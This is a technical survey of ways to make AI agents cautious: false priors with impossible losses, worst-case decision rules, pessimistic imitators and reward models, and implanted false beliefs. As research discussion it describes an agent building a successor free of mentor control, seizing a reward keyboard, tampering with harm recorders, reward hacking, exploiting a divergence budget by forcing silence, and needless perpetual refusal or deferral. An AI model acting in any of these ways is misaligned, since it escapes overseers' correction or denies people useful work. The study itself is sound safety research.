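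Without a mentor, a sensor that stays stuck at −99 could make an agent reckless, because the agent will come to expect −99 from its familiar action. Suppose a novel action seems to have a 90% chance of giving −99 and a 10% chance of giving 1. Its expected reward is −89, which is better than −99, so the agent takes it. The imagined loss deters an agent only while it expects something better from its familiar action. The Golden Handcuffs agent would hand control to a mentor in this situation, presumably for as long as the fault lasted.

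A designer could add a filter that replaces any reward outside the real range with the nearest real reward. A dead sensor would then give the agent the worst real reward instead of the impossible one. The filter would also hide the fault from the agent, so the operators would need a separate alarm.

### A successor without the false prior

Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the Golden Handcuffs agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. The mentors could then lose control, because the rule that calls them is part of the original agent's program.

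The original agent has some reason not to build a successor with accurate beliefs, because it judges successors by its own beliefs and would see this one as reckless. If it believes the novel action has a 0.3% chance of losing 99, it expects a successor that takes the action to earn 0.7, and one that shares its beliefs and avoids the action to earn 0.8. It also plans as if no mentor will ever take over, so it has no motive to build a successor just to escape its mentors.

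That reason weakens as the agent's own caution fades. An agent that no longer fears the novel action expects a fearful successor to lose 0.2 each time it refuses, so it would prefer to build one without the fear. That successor might then have no protection in other novel situations. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* suggests that an AI might change its own utility function so that giving in to a Pascal's mugger was no longer its best choice. Similarly, an agent that expected people to exploit its fear of −L might build a successor that could not be threatened.

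Corollary 6 helps if building a successor counts as a novel event, because the agent then can't do it before a mentor has. But mentors who routinely write and run software create many precedents for starting a new program. A description that distinguishes a dangerous successor from an ordinary script might be too long for any practical value of L to cover.

Ebtekar and Cohen leave the prevention of unsafe successors to future work. In the meantime, operators could limit the agent's access to computers and its permission to start new programs. These limits would work the same way whatever the agent's prior.

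## Could honest uncertainty or different preferences give the same caution?

A designer who wants to avoid the side effects of a false belief could try to get the same refusals from an agent with accurate beliefs. The designer could change what the agent values, or have it prepare for the worst hypothesis it considers plausible instead of averaging over all of them.

### Exchanging beliefs for utilities

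An agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, and only these products affect its choices. Suppose a familiar action has a utility of 0.8 and a novel one has a utility of 1, but a false prior gives the novel action a 2% chance of a utility of −99. The agent values the novel action at 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−99), or −1, and refuses it. An agent that knew the action was harmless would also value it at −1 if its designer subtracted a penalty of 2 from the action's utility.

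Someone watching a single choice couldn't tell the two agents apart. According to *utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, professional traders often make use of this by modelling losses as more likely than they are, to make the mathematics easier.

The two agents respond differently to evidence. Suppose the first agent's 2% comes from a weight of 0.2 on the hypothesis that losses occur 10% of the time. After watching a mentor take the novel action safely 24 times, it takes the action too. The second agent learns nothing from the demonstrations, because it already knew the action was harmless. Its penalty stays at 2, so it would refuse even after a million demonstrations.

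No prior over the same possibilities could make an agent behave like that second one. In a reply to Armstrong's *Utility vs Probability*, another contributor worked out when a change of belief can replace a change of utility. It can't if the change of utility reverses the agent's preference in a world that the agent is sure it inhabits.

A change of utility can copy a false prior even while the agent learns, but the designer has to attach it to a hypothesis instead of an action. Suppose the novel action pays 0.2 more than the familiar one in a safe world and 99.8 less in a dangerous one. An agent with a false prior puts the odds of the dangerous world at 1 to 100, so its preference for the novel action is proportional to

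1 × (−99.8) + 100 × 0.2 = −79.8

An honest agent puts the odds at 1 to 10,000 and would take the action. If the designer multiplies everything at stake in the dangerous world by 100, the honest agent's preference becomes proportional to

1 × (−9,980) + 10,000 × 0.2 = −7,980

which is exactly 100 times the first figure. New evidence multiplies both agents' odds by the same factor, so the match lasts. Both start taking the novel action at the same moment, when the first agent's odds fall below 1 to 499.

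*Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, a chapter on decision theory for economists, derives the same equivalence for someone who must choose between two statistical models. The best rule is to pick model 1 if

log(ℓ₁ ÷ ℓ₂) ≥ log(u₂ ÷ u₁) + log(π₂ ÷ π₁)

where ℓ is the probability each model gave to the data, u is the value of picking that model when it is true, and π is its prior weight. Prior odds of 9 to 1 for model 1 lead to the same choice as even odds with nine times as much at stake on model 1, whatever the data turn out to be.

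Exchanging a false prior for different preferences has two requirements. The possible outcomes must be varied enough for a utility function to treat the hypotheses differently, and the honest prior must give some weight to every hypothesis that the false prior fears. The Golden Handcuffs agent fails the second requirement if its designer is certain that a reward of −L can't occur, because raising the stakes has no effect on a hypothesis with zero weight. The designer must then change how the agent values outcomes that can happen.

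One such change is to cap the agent's utility. Suppose rewards above about 0.8016 are worth no more to it than 0.8016, and it honestly gives the novel action a probability p of yielding 0. The novel action is then worth 0.8016 × (1 − p), which beats the familiar action's 0.8 only if p is below 0.002, the same threshold that an impossible loss of 99 produced. This agent is cautious about an outcome that could actually happen, and it becomes bolder as evidence comes in, but the designer has to know in advance how good the familiar action is. The cap also removes nearly all of the agent's reason to look for anything better.

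### Preparing for the worst of several priors

Someone who doesn't trust any one prior can use a set of them. Under maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized in 1989, an agent scores each action by its lowest expected utility across the priors in the set, then picks the action with the highest score. Statisticians call the same idea Γ-minimax, where Γ is the set of priors. They usually work with losses, so they choose the decision whose largest expected loss is smallest.

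Suppose the chance that the novel action gives a reward of 0 ranges from 0 to 0.3 across the priors in the set. The action's expected reward then ranges from 0.7 to 1, so a maxmin agent uses 0.7 and stays with the familiar action, which gives 0.8. An agent that averaged evenly over the set would expect 0.85 and take the novel action.

How long this caution lasts depends on which priors are in the set. If the most pessimistic prior is a Beta(3, 7) distribution over loss rates, its estimate after n safe demonstrations is 3 ÷ (10 + n), and six demonstrations bring it below 0.2. But if the set also contains a prior that assigns probability 1 to a 30% loss rate, the agent refuses forever, because no evidence can change that prior and the rule as stated doesn't discount priors for poor past predictions.

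Under suitable conditions, a maxmin agent makes the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian with a particular "worst-case prior". *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* calculates this prior for the choice between two models. If correctly identifying each model is equally valuable, the prior gives them equal weight. If identifying model 2 is half as valuable, the weights become 22% and 78%. The agent therefore behaves as though it had a distorted prior, but the distortion varies from task to task with the stakes.

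The connection with false priors is closest when the set contains every contaminated prior (1 − ε)π₀ + εq. The worst q puts all its weight on the worst outcome, so before seeing any evidence, the agent acts as if its designer had given that outcome an extra weight of ε.

A softer version lets the agent consider any prior but charges a cost for moving away from its honest one. If that cost is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the value of an action is

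−ξ × ln(Σ weight × e^(−reward ÷ ξ))

where the sum runs over the hypotheses, each with its honest weight and the average reward it predicts, and a small ξ means a strong dislike of uncertainty about which hypothesis is right. Suppose ξ is 0.1 and the agent honestly gives a weight of 0.001 to the hypothesis that the novel action pays 0. It values the action at about 0.69 and refuses, and it goes on refusing until that weight drops below about 0.0003. This is even stricter than the 0.002 threshold in the example with a loss of 99, and it requires no impossible loss.

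### The worst of the most probable world-models

Cohen and Hutter's agent can drop hypotheses from consideration as evidence counts against them, so they don't control its behavior forever. The agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. It then follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

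Say four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. The third predicts that a novel action will lead to zero reward forever, and the others predict a steady reward of 1. If β is 0.85, the agent considers only the first two models and takes the action. If β is 0.95, it considers the first three and refuses. An agent that averaged over all four would value the action at 0.92 and take it.

This kind of pessimism could stop an agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose the agent has two models that fit everything it has seen. In one, rewards depend on the operators' approval, and in the other, they depend on what someone types on a certain keyboard. If the keyboard model has a weight of 0.9, seizing the keyboard has an expected reward of 0.9, more than the 0.8 from ordinary work. An agent that judges each action by whichever model gives it the lower reward expects zero from seizing the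 keyboard, so it keeps working.

The agent also needs a rule for when to defer to its mentor. At each step, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. For example, if the mentor would earn 0.9, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent defers with probability 0.2. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is zero.

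Cohen and Hutter's Theorem 11 concerns an event E that has never happened, such as some catastrophe. The probability that the agent ever causes E before a mentor does is at most

(1 − β) ÷ (c × w_μ)

Here w_μ is the prior weight of the true environment. The constant c compares this with the weight of a twin environment that behaves like the true one until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. The set of world-models must include the twin, so a computer must be able to check for E within the time and memory that the world-models may use.

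Until E happens, the true environment and its twin predict the same things, so the ratio of their weights stays at c. If the twin's weight is greater than 1 − β, the other models together weigh less than β, so the agent must include the twin in its set to reach β. The agent's worst-case value for causing E is then zero, and it either does something else or defers. The theorem's guarantee could fail only if the twin's weight fell too low, and Cohen and Hutter bound the probability of that.

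Ebtekar and Cohen's proof uses a similar hypothesis, but their agent averages over its hypotheses, so an improbable one matters only if it predicts an enormous loss. Cohen and Hutter's agent ignores how probable each model in its set is, so a predicted reward of zero is bad enough to matter. Their set-up assumes that real rewards never fall to zero, but only the guarantee that the agent will eventually stop deferring depends on this, not the safety theorem.

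Ebtekar and Cohen describe the older agent as more complicated, with a looser safety bound that depends on the complexity of the environment. This dependence can force β to be extremely close to 1. For example, if w_μ is 2^(−100) and c is 2^(−30), keeping the chance of causing E below 1% requires 1 − β to be less than about 7 × 10^(−42). The Golden Handcuffs agent needs a penalty of around 2³⁰ times an unknown constant, regardless of w_μ. Its performance guarantee is also stronger, since Cohen and Hutter prove only that their agent eventually does at least as well as one mentor, without saying how soon.

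Cohen has pointed out that a β high enough to be safe might make the agent useless because it would always defer. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, repeated this concern in a summary of the work. The probability of deferring tends to zero for any β below 1, so the agent would not always defer, but a calculation suggests that the concern is justified in practice. Under a simplicity prior, for every step t there is a model in which the world continues normally until t and then gives zero reward whatever the agent does. While that model's weight exceeds 1 − β, the agent has to defer at step t. Suppose the agent gives the true environment a weight of one half, and that describing each of these models takes 20 bits more than describing the true environment, plus the bits needed to write t. With the β from the last example, the agent would defer at every step until about step 10³⁰.

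A pessimistic agent can still behave differently from its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of one half. Whatever β is, the agent favours the better action in the long run, so an observer will eventually become 99% certain that no fair coin is making the choices. The mentor alone would probably never make an observer this certain. With a high enough β, Theorem 11 implies that the mentor will probably take the action that finally brings the observer to 99% certainty, but the agent can still take many of the actions that lead up to it.

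### Bounding the probability of harm

Cohen and Hutter's agent measures danger by lost reward. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) treats harm as an event separate from reward and uses pessimism only to decide which actions to block. It compares the problem to consulting a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data, when one unknown member is right. A vote might overrule that member, but an action is safe enough if even the most worried member thinks so.

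In practice the members aren't equally credible, so Bengio and colleagues keep a theory only if its posterior weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. With weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, an α of 0.1 keeps the first two theories, and an α of 0.05 keeps the first three. If α is less than δ × w_μ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the theories kept.

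They tested this on a simulated "exploding bandit". An agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times, and the game ended in an explosion if any reward went above a certain level. The rewards depended on a hidden string of ten binary digits, and the agent started with equal weight on all 1,024 possible strings. Each guardrail blocked actions whose estimated probability of causing an explosion was above a set limit.

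In 10,000 games at each setting, a guardrail with α near 1 rarely blocked anything and allowed frequent explosions. With α near 0, it blocked almost every action, which left few explosions but little reward. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that simply averaged over the posterior, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. A 95% guarantee here would need an α below about 0.00005, towards the end of the range where the guardrail blocks almost everything and is least useful. The experiment gives little reason to prefer worst-case estimates to an honest average, at least in a world this simple.

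The method also needs data about harm, which a false prior doesn't. If those data come from a recording system, a theory about real harm and a theory about recorded harm make the same predictions until the system fails. A small enough α will probably keep both theories in the set, so the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with the recorder if the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful. If tampering happens anyway, the false records will favour the wrong theory. The Golden Handcuffs agent is also cautious about a first act of tampering, but it doesn't need a theory of why tampering would be harmful.

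### Sets of distributions and an impossible reward

All of these guarantees assume that the agent's hypotheses include the truth. Infra-Bayesianism, which grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research on AI alignment, is meant to work without this assumption. Each hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, so an agent can describe part of the world without claiming anything about the rest. The agent judges a policy by its worst expected result under any distribution in the set.

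*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates this with two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A predictor called Omega picks which one to ask. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his answers don't affect which question he gets, so he expects to gain five cents and bets. But Omega knows how he will answer and picks a question he will get wrong if there is one. Bob wins only if he would have been right about both, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. Ingrid's hypothesis includes every way Omega might choose the question. Her worst-case expectation from betting is negative, so she declines.

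Ingrid is cautious because she admits that she doesn't know how Omega chooses, and she has no false belief about it. Averaging over the possibilities would not give the same result. Daniel Filan asked Kosoy about this in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022), using a hypothesis that covers the even bits of a sequence and leaves the odd ones open. Kosoy's first objection was the technical one that in an infinite-dimensional space it is very unclear what the average would be. Even where an average exists, it might give each odd bit 50–50 odds, and the agent would then accept the kind of bet that ruined Bob.

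An agent that always prepares for the worst can also change its mind for bad reasons. Suppose a light will turn green or red with equal probability. Model A predicts a reward of 0.2 after green and 0.9 after red, and model B predicts 0.4 after green and 0.1 after red. Before the light turns on, B is the worse case, with an average reward of 0.25 against A's 0.55. If the light turns green, a naive agent compares only the rewards after green, so it starts guarding against A and might abandon a good plan. Infra-Bayesian updating also counts the reward each model predicted for red. A's total is still 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 and B's is still 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, so the agent keeps guarding against B.

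Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In a simple repeated-choice problem with unknown probabilities, it had lower worst-case regret than standard agents. If all its uncertainty is ordinary probability, it behaves like a Bayesian agent.

They also tested it on Newcomb's problem, where an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent one holding $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million only if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone. The infra-Bayesian agent took only the opaque box, which is the best policy if the predictor is accurate.

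For such problems, infra-Bayesian theory uses an impossible, infinite reward called Nirvana, which the agent receives if it acts differently from what the predictor foresaw. This removes mistaken predictions from the worst case, since an infinite reward can't be the worst outcome. If the agent plans to take only the opaque box, it gets $1 million if the predictor foresaw this and Nirvana if not, so the worst case is $1 million. The worst case for taking both boxes is $1,000. Nirvana never occurs when the predictor is right.

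Like the Golden Handcuffs penalty, Nirvana is a reward that the true environment never gives, but it has nothing to do with making the agent cautious. Replacing Nirvana with an infinitely bad outcome would give every policy the same worst case, a wrong prediction followed by that outcome, so the agent would have no basis for choosing between policies. The impossible loss in Ebtekar and Cohen's design works because it is finite and the agent averages over it.

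### Pessimism from an honest universal prior

Cole Wyeth has conjectured that a computable planner facing a universal prior should plan for the worst anyway. The idea comes from a result that if inputs are drawn from a universal distribution, an algorithm's average running time is within a constant factor of its worst-case running time. This happens because the worst input of a given length has a short description ("the input of this length on which this algorithm is slowest"), and a universal distribution gives substantial weight to anything with a short description.

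In the same way, a short program could simulate a computable planner and construct an environment that exploits its weaknesses. Wyeth had notes that mostly proved a rough version of the conjecture but set the project aside and offered it to others, so it is still unproved. Even if the conjecture is true, these environments might not make the planner much more cautious. Running times have no upper limit, so a slow enough input can dominate the average even if its weight is only 1 in 1,000. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a hostile environment with that weight can lower a plan's value by at most 0.001. A false prior removes this limit by including an impossible loss.

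### Staying close to a demonstrator

A designer can also leave the agent's beliefs and rewards alone and limit how far its behaviour may depart from a trusted person's. Developers of language models do something similar when they train a model on rewards but penalise its divergence (usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence) from a base model that imitates human text.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* why this can fail if the base model is a Bayesian imitation of the trusted person. Suppose the person would never take a certain action, but the imitator is uncertain and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. Taking the action then adds only about 6.9 nats to the agent's divergence from the imitator (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while its divergence from the person would be infinite.

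Novel situations are especially dangerous. For every hypothesis about the person, the imitator also assigns some probability to one in which the person behaves the same way until some unprecedented event E, then pursues maximum reward above all else. If the switch takes 50 extra bits to describe, the agent can make the same switch after E for a one-time penalty of at most about 50 bits. More demonstrations don't refute such hypotheses, because E hasn't happened yet. They help only as the simplest unprecedented events occur and so stop being unprecedented, which happens extremely slowly.

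A similar hypothesis keeps the Golden Handcuffs agent cautious, because that agent treats the possible change as a risk. But if an agent is allowed to do anything a demonstrator might plausibly do, the same uncertainty about the demonstrator's behavior allows it more actions.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral was both the student and the base model. The agent could diverge from the base model by at most 10 or 20 nats in total over each 256-token conversation.

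The agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The agent used most of its divergence budget early on to get both sides to stop talking, and staying silent after that used very little. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the original teacher to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget, although the average divergence per token was lower.

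A budget of 10 nats roughly allows behaviour that the base model would show once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 human teachers would answer a student's remarks with repeated silence, so the imitator had probably overestimated how often people do this. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can exploit an imitator's uncertainty about simple behaviour, but it doesn't test whether a powerful agent would wait for an unprecedented event and then seize control.

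Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses gives it. Suppose one hypothesis gives action A a probability of 0.7 and action B 0.3, and another gives each 0.5. The imitator then takes A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.2. If the leading hypotheses include the truth, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so an agent that stays within its budget relative to the imitator also stays within that budget relative to the demonstrator. Nobody has found a practical way to build this imitator for a large language model. It could also hold back an agent whose best strategies look nothing like human behaviour.

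### What a false prior offers in exchange

Worst-case methods and false priors treat small risks differently. Suppose a novel action pays 1, but a hypothesis with a weight of 0.003 predicts a disaster with a penalty of 99. An agent that averages over its hypotheses values the novel action at 0.7, so it refuses if the familiar action pays 0.8 and accepts if the familiar action pays only 0.1. Cohen and Hutter's agent with β at 0.999 refuses in both cases, because the disaster hypothesis is certain to be in the set from which it takes the worst case, and the size of the benefit doesn't matter. If β were low enough to leave the hypothesis out, the agent would accept in both.

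Ignoring improbable hypotheses protects the agent from blackmail. A threat outside the set of hypotheses it considers has no effect, however terrible the threat is, whereas a larger L makes the Golden Handcuffs agent more sensitive to threats. But the designer has to set β according to the weight of the true hypothesis, which may be extremely small in a complicated world, and Bengio and colleagues' α has the same drawback. The false prior's safety theorem avoids this requirement, which seems to be the false prior's main advantage over the other methods.

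The main drawback of a deliberately misspecified prior is that it makes the agent's forecasts wrong. If an operator asks how likely a planned action is to go badly, an agent with honest beliefs and a pessimistic decision rule can answer from its posterior. The Golden Handcuffs agent's answer would include losses that cannot happen, and the operator would have to work out how much of the stated risk was real.

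## What happens when the idea is tried in trained systems?

Researchers have built deliberately pessimistic predictions into trained systems since at least 2020, mostly to stop those systems from exploiting their own errors. The experiments closest to using a false prior involve simulated robots that learn from a fixed set of records, language models that learn from a pessimistic score, and language models that developers train to believe false statements. None of these experiments gives a Bayesian agent a prior with an impossible loss and then lets it learn, so each is evidence about the idea only to the extent that it resembles that setup.

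### An invented state for everything unfamiliar

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from records of past behaviour and can't try actions itself. It can train a model to predict what each action will do, but the model will often be wrong about actions that rarely appear in the records. An agent that plans with the model looks for the actions with the highest predicted reward, and that prediction may be high only because the model is wrong.

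*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) deliberately makes the agent's model wrong in a safer direction. The method treats a combination of state and action as known if the model's probabilities for the next state are guaranteed to be within a total variation distance α of the true ones, and as unknown otherwise. It then alters the model so that every unknown combination leads to an invented state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. R-max also sends unknown combinations to an invented state, but the agent receives the maximum reward there.

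Suppose real rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and κ is 1. A familiar action that gives a reward of 0.8 forever has a value of 80. An unknown action that gives a reward of 1 once and then leads to HALT has a value of 1 − 99, or −98, so the agent refuses it.

The reward of −1 is possible in this example, and only HALT is false. The altered model makes HALT certain to follow an unknown action, so any reward there below about 0.798 would deter the agent. In this respect, MOReL is closer to a dogmatic prior than to the Golden Handcuffs agent, although the records determine which actions lead to disaster, so the designer doesn't have to choose a policy beforehand. The agent also never revises the false part of its model, because it stops learning before deployment.

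Kidambi and colleagues prove that the altered model never overrates a plan by much. They also show that the agent's expected total reward falls short of the best possible by at most

ε + 4R ÷ (1 − γ) × D + 4γR ÷ (1 − γ)² × α + 2R ÷ (1 − γ) × E[γ^T]

Here R is the size of the largest reward, ε is the planner's own error, and D is the total variation distance between the true and estimated starting conditions. T is the first step at which the best policy would do something unknown, and E[γ^T] is the expected value of γ^T.

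More records reduce D and α, but the last term remains if the records never show what the best policy does. With the figures above, that term is about 73 if T is 100 and 1.3 if T is 500, on a scale where total reward runs from −100 to 100. In the worst case, no other offline method could improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. Keeping the third term below 2 also requires a very small α, about 0.00005 or less.

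Nobody can give such guarantees for a real neural network, so Kidambi and colleagues trained four networks and treated a combination of state and action as unknown if any two networks' predictions differed by more than a set amount. They tested this method, MOReL, on four simulated walking robots, with five datasets for each. MOReL had the highest average score on 12 of the 20 datasets, while the next best method led on 5. On D4RL, a benchmark where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100, MOReL averaged 64.4 over 12 datasets, compared with 54.9 for the second-best method.

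The effect of pessimism is clearer in a comparison with an agent that planned in the unaltered model. That agent at first did about as well as earlier methods, but on three of the four robots its performance could collapse after a few hundred rounds of training, while MOReL improved steadily. MOReL's performance still depended on the quality of its training data. The four-legged robot scored 3,663 when it learned from a partly trained policy's behaviour and only 1,001 when it learned from random movements.

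These results may not test the construction Kidambi and colleagues describe. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the code for their method has no HALT state and uses a penalty significantly different from the one in their paper. The experiments therefore support pessimism about unfamiliar actions in general more than they support this particular false belief.

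### When pessimism costs performance

Pessimism is still standard in offline learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that, in theory, a pessimistic agent needs data covering only one good policy, whereas without pessimism the data must cover every policy the agent might consider, because it could choose one it overrates. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links the dominance of pessimism to the usual assumption that the agent's policy is fixed once training ends, so it can't correct its errors afterward.

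Some recent methods use milder versions. In *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), unfamiliar actions also lead to an invented state, but the reward there is 0 instead of a large loss. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports high performance on 22 of 29 tasks, with a penalty that works well even at low settings.

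In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), Ni, Derman and colleagues asked whether an agent needs added pessimism. They trained 100 networks on the same records and treated them as equally probable hypotheses, a rough approximation of an undistorted Bayesian posterior. The agent then learned to maximise its average reward across them.

The simplest test had two slot machines. The first paid out half the time, and the records contained only plays of that machine. The networks agreed closely about the first machine, but their disagreement about the second was roughly ten times as large. An agent with a large enough penalty for disagreement always played the first machine. The agent without a penalty briefly tried the second and then settled on whichever was better. It lost a little when the second machine was worse and gained a lot when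 it was better.

They also added penalties to the full system, which they tested on simulated walking robots, a robotic hand and an ant-like robot in a maze. A penalty setting of 1 subtracts 1 from the imagined reward of an action whose uncertainty equals the average in the dataset. The table gives the average scores.

| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, D4RL (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
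| Walking, NeoRL (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robotic hand (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Maze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

This experiment is probably the closest offline learning has come to testing a false prior, because it adds invented losses to a system whose beliefs are otherwise meant to be accurate. But the penalty is attached to actions rather than to a hypothesis, so good results don't refute it. The experiment therefore shows the downside of caution that never fades.

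Results also differed widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. A penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on one dataset for a hopping robot, but heavy penalties significantly lowered the scores on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets. This makes sense, because an agent that keeps to familiar behaviour does well only if that behaviour was good. Without a penalty, the system was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality ones with moderately varied records, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow records, where competing pessimistic methods usually did better.

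The table somewhat favours the agent without a penalty. Ni and colleagues tuned the system's other settings for that agent and reused them when they added penalties. The last two rows also leave out five tasks on which that agent scored about zero, where a penalty could only have raised the score.

Comparisons between methods from different research groups are even less reliable. In *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) point out that many supposedly offline methods rely on extensive, unreported trials in the real environment to choose their settings. A lead of a few points may therefore reflect the number of trials more than the method.

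Pessimism that helps during offline training can hold an agent back once it starts to learn from its own experience. In the *ANCHOR* (2026) experiments, versions without a pessimistic penalty ended up as good or better on all four tasks, but removing the old records often made performance drop sharply at the start of online learning. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses pessimism mainly as a starting point. A pessimistic model built from old records supplies a safe first policy, and the agent's uncertainty about the world then changes as it collects data. This approach is closer to how Ebtekar and Cohen's agent works.

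### Pessimistic scores for language models

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The reward model can badly overrate answers unlike any it has seen, and the language model then learns to produce them, which is a form of reward hacking. Developers usually defend against this by penalising the language model for diverging from its original behaviour, but Cohen and colleagues' experiment with the silent teacher showed that such a penalty can fail.

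Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, made the reward model itself pessimistic. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Their method, PET, looks for the reward model r that minimises

(average score of the chosen answers − average score of the reference answers) + β × prediction error

The prediction error measures how badly r predicts the human comparisons, and β sets the weight of that error. PET finds the chosen answers by drawing 64 candidates for each prompt from a base model and keeping the one that r scores highest. It then adjusts r to lower that answer's score relative to an ordinary answer's, while still fitting the human comparisons, and repeats these steps with the new r.

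Suppose two reward models fit the comparisons equally well, and both give an ordinary summary a score of 3. The first gives a strange, repetitive summary a score of 9, and the second gives it 2. PET selects the second model, because a language model trained on it would not score higher by writing the strange summary.

One test of PET used language models with about a billion parameters to summarise online posts. Another language model judged how often their summaries beat human-written ones. With the ordinary reward model, the win rate was 40.2% with a penalty for diverging from the original behaviour and 7.2% without it. With the pessimistic reward model, the win rate was 36.0% with the penalty and 40.8% without it.

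Pessimism therefore almost completely replaced the usual defence but hardly improved on it. The gap between 40.8% and 40.2% is small, and PET won between 50.1% and 72% of its head-to-head comparisons with six other methods. Its lead was clearer on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where it scored 98.3 and the next best method scored 95.0.

Xu, Kang and colleagues also prove that the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy of the same kind that the human comparisons cover, if the set of possible reward models includes the true one. This guarantee is very weak in practice because, with rewards from −5 to 5, even the most favourable case needs about 5.6 million comparisons before the formula rules out anything with 95% confidence.

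Ebtekar and Cohen cite this work as evidence that people can train pessimism into neural networks. It does show that, but PET is more like preparing for the worst plausible hypothesis than like holding a false prior. It has no impossible outcome, and the pessimistic model must still fit the data. PET also doesn't make the trained model hold back when evidence is thin. Without the divergence penalty, the model's divergence from its original behaviour was 114, compared with about 12 with it, and the model still wrote good summaries that far from its original behaviour.

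A later experiment found that another kind of conservatism can make reward hacking worse. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on fixed preference data at three levels of conservatism. They then trained each version further against learned reward models and measured its true accuracy on school mathematics problems. Reward hacking in the second stage did more damage as the conservatism of the first stage increased.

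The researchers attribute the result to conservative training making the model's answers less varied. The answers fell into a narrow region where the reward models disagreed more, and further training exploited those disagreements faster. With only three settings, a perfect ordering would happen by chance one time in six, so the evidence for a general trend is weak. The curve the researchers fitted to find the best setting also rests on just three points. Still, the result suggests that caution in one stage of training may not carry over to the next. The conservatism here restricted the model's behaviour and involved no belief about danger, so it's unclear whether a prior that assigns probability to impossible losses would have the same effect.

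### False beliefs implanted in language models

Developers can also try to give a language model a false belief directly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), working with researchers at Anthropic, tested how deep such beliefs go. Their main method was synthetic document finetuning. They wrote a detailed description of a world in which some false statement is true, then had a language model generate 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

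They compared this with two other methods. One put the most convincing argument they could find into the model's instructions, and the other edited the parts of the network that store a fact. They used 24 false statements, ranging from plausible claims about recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

The models trained on documents used their new beliefs in practical tasks. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F applied this belief when asked to write code for a smart oven. The beliefs also affected distant conclusions, as when the false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* also examines this spread, including whether a model trained to believe in a new planet expects new astronomy textbooks. A designer who implants a fear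 of one action should therefore expect other beliefs to change too.

Most of the implanted beliefs survived questioning. Slocum and colleagues told the models that someone had just trained them on something false and that they should answer from first principles, but this reduced belief only slightly. They also had another language model argue against each belief over four turns, pointing out contradictions. The trained models mostly kept the belief and sometimes tried to persuade the other model of it. Models given the false claim only in their instructions often gave it up. The pessimistic instructions in the *Epistemic Traps* experiments may have produced beliefs that were similarly easy to dislodge.

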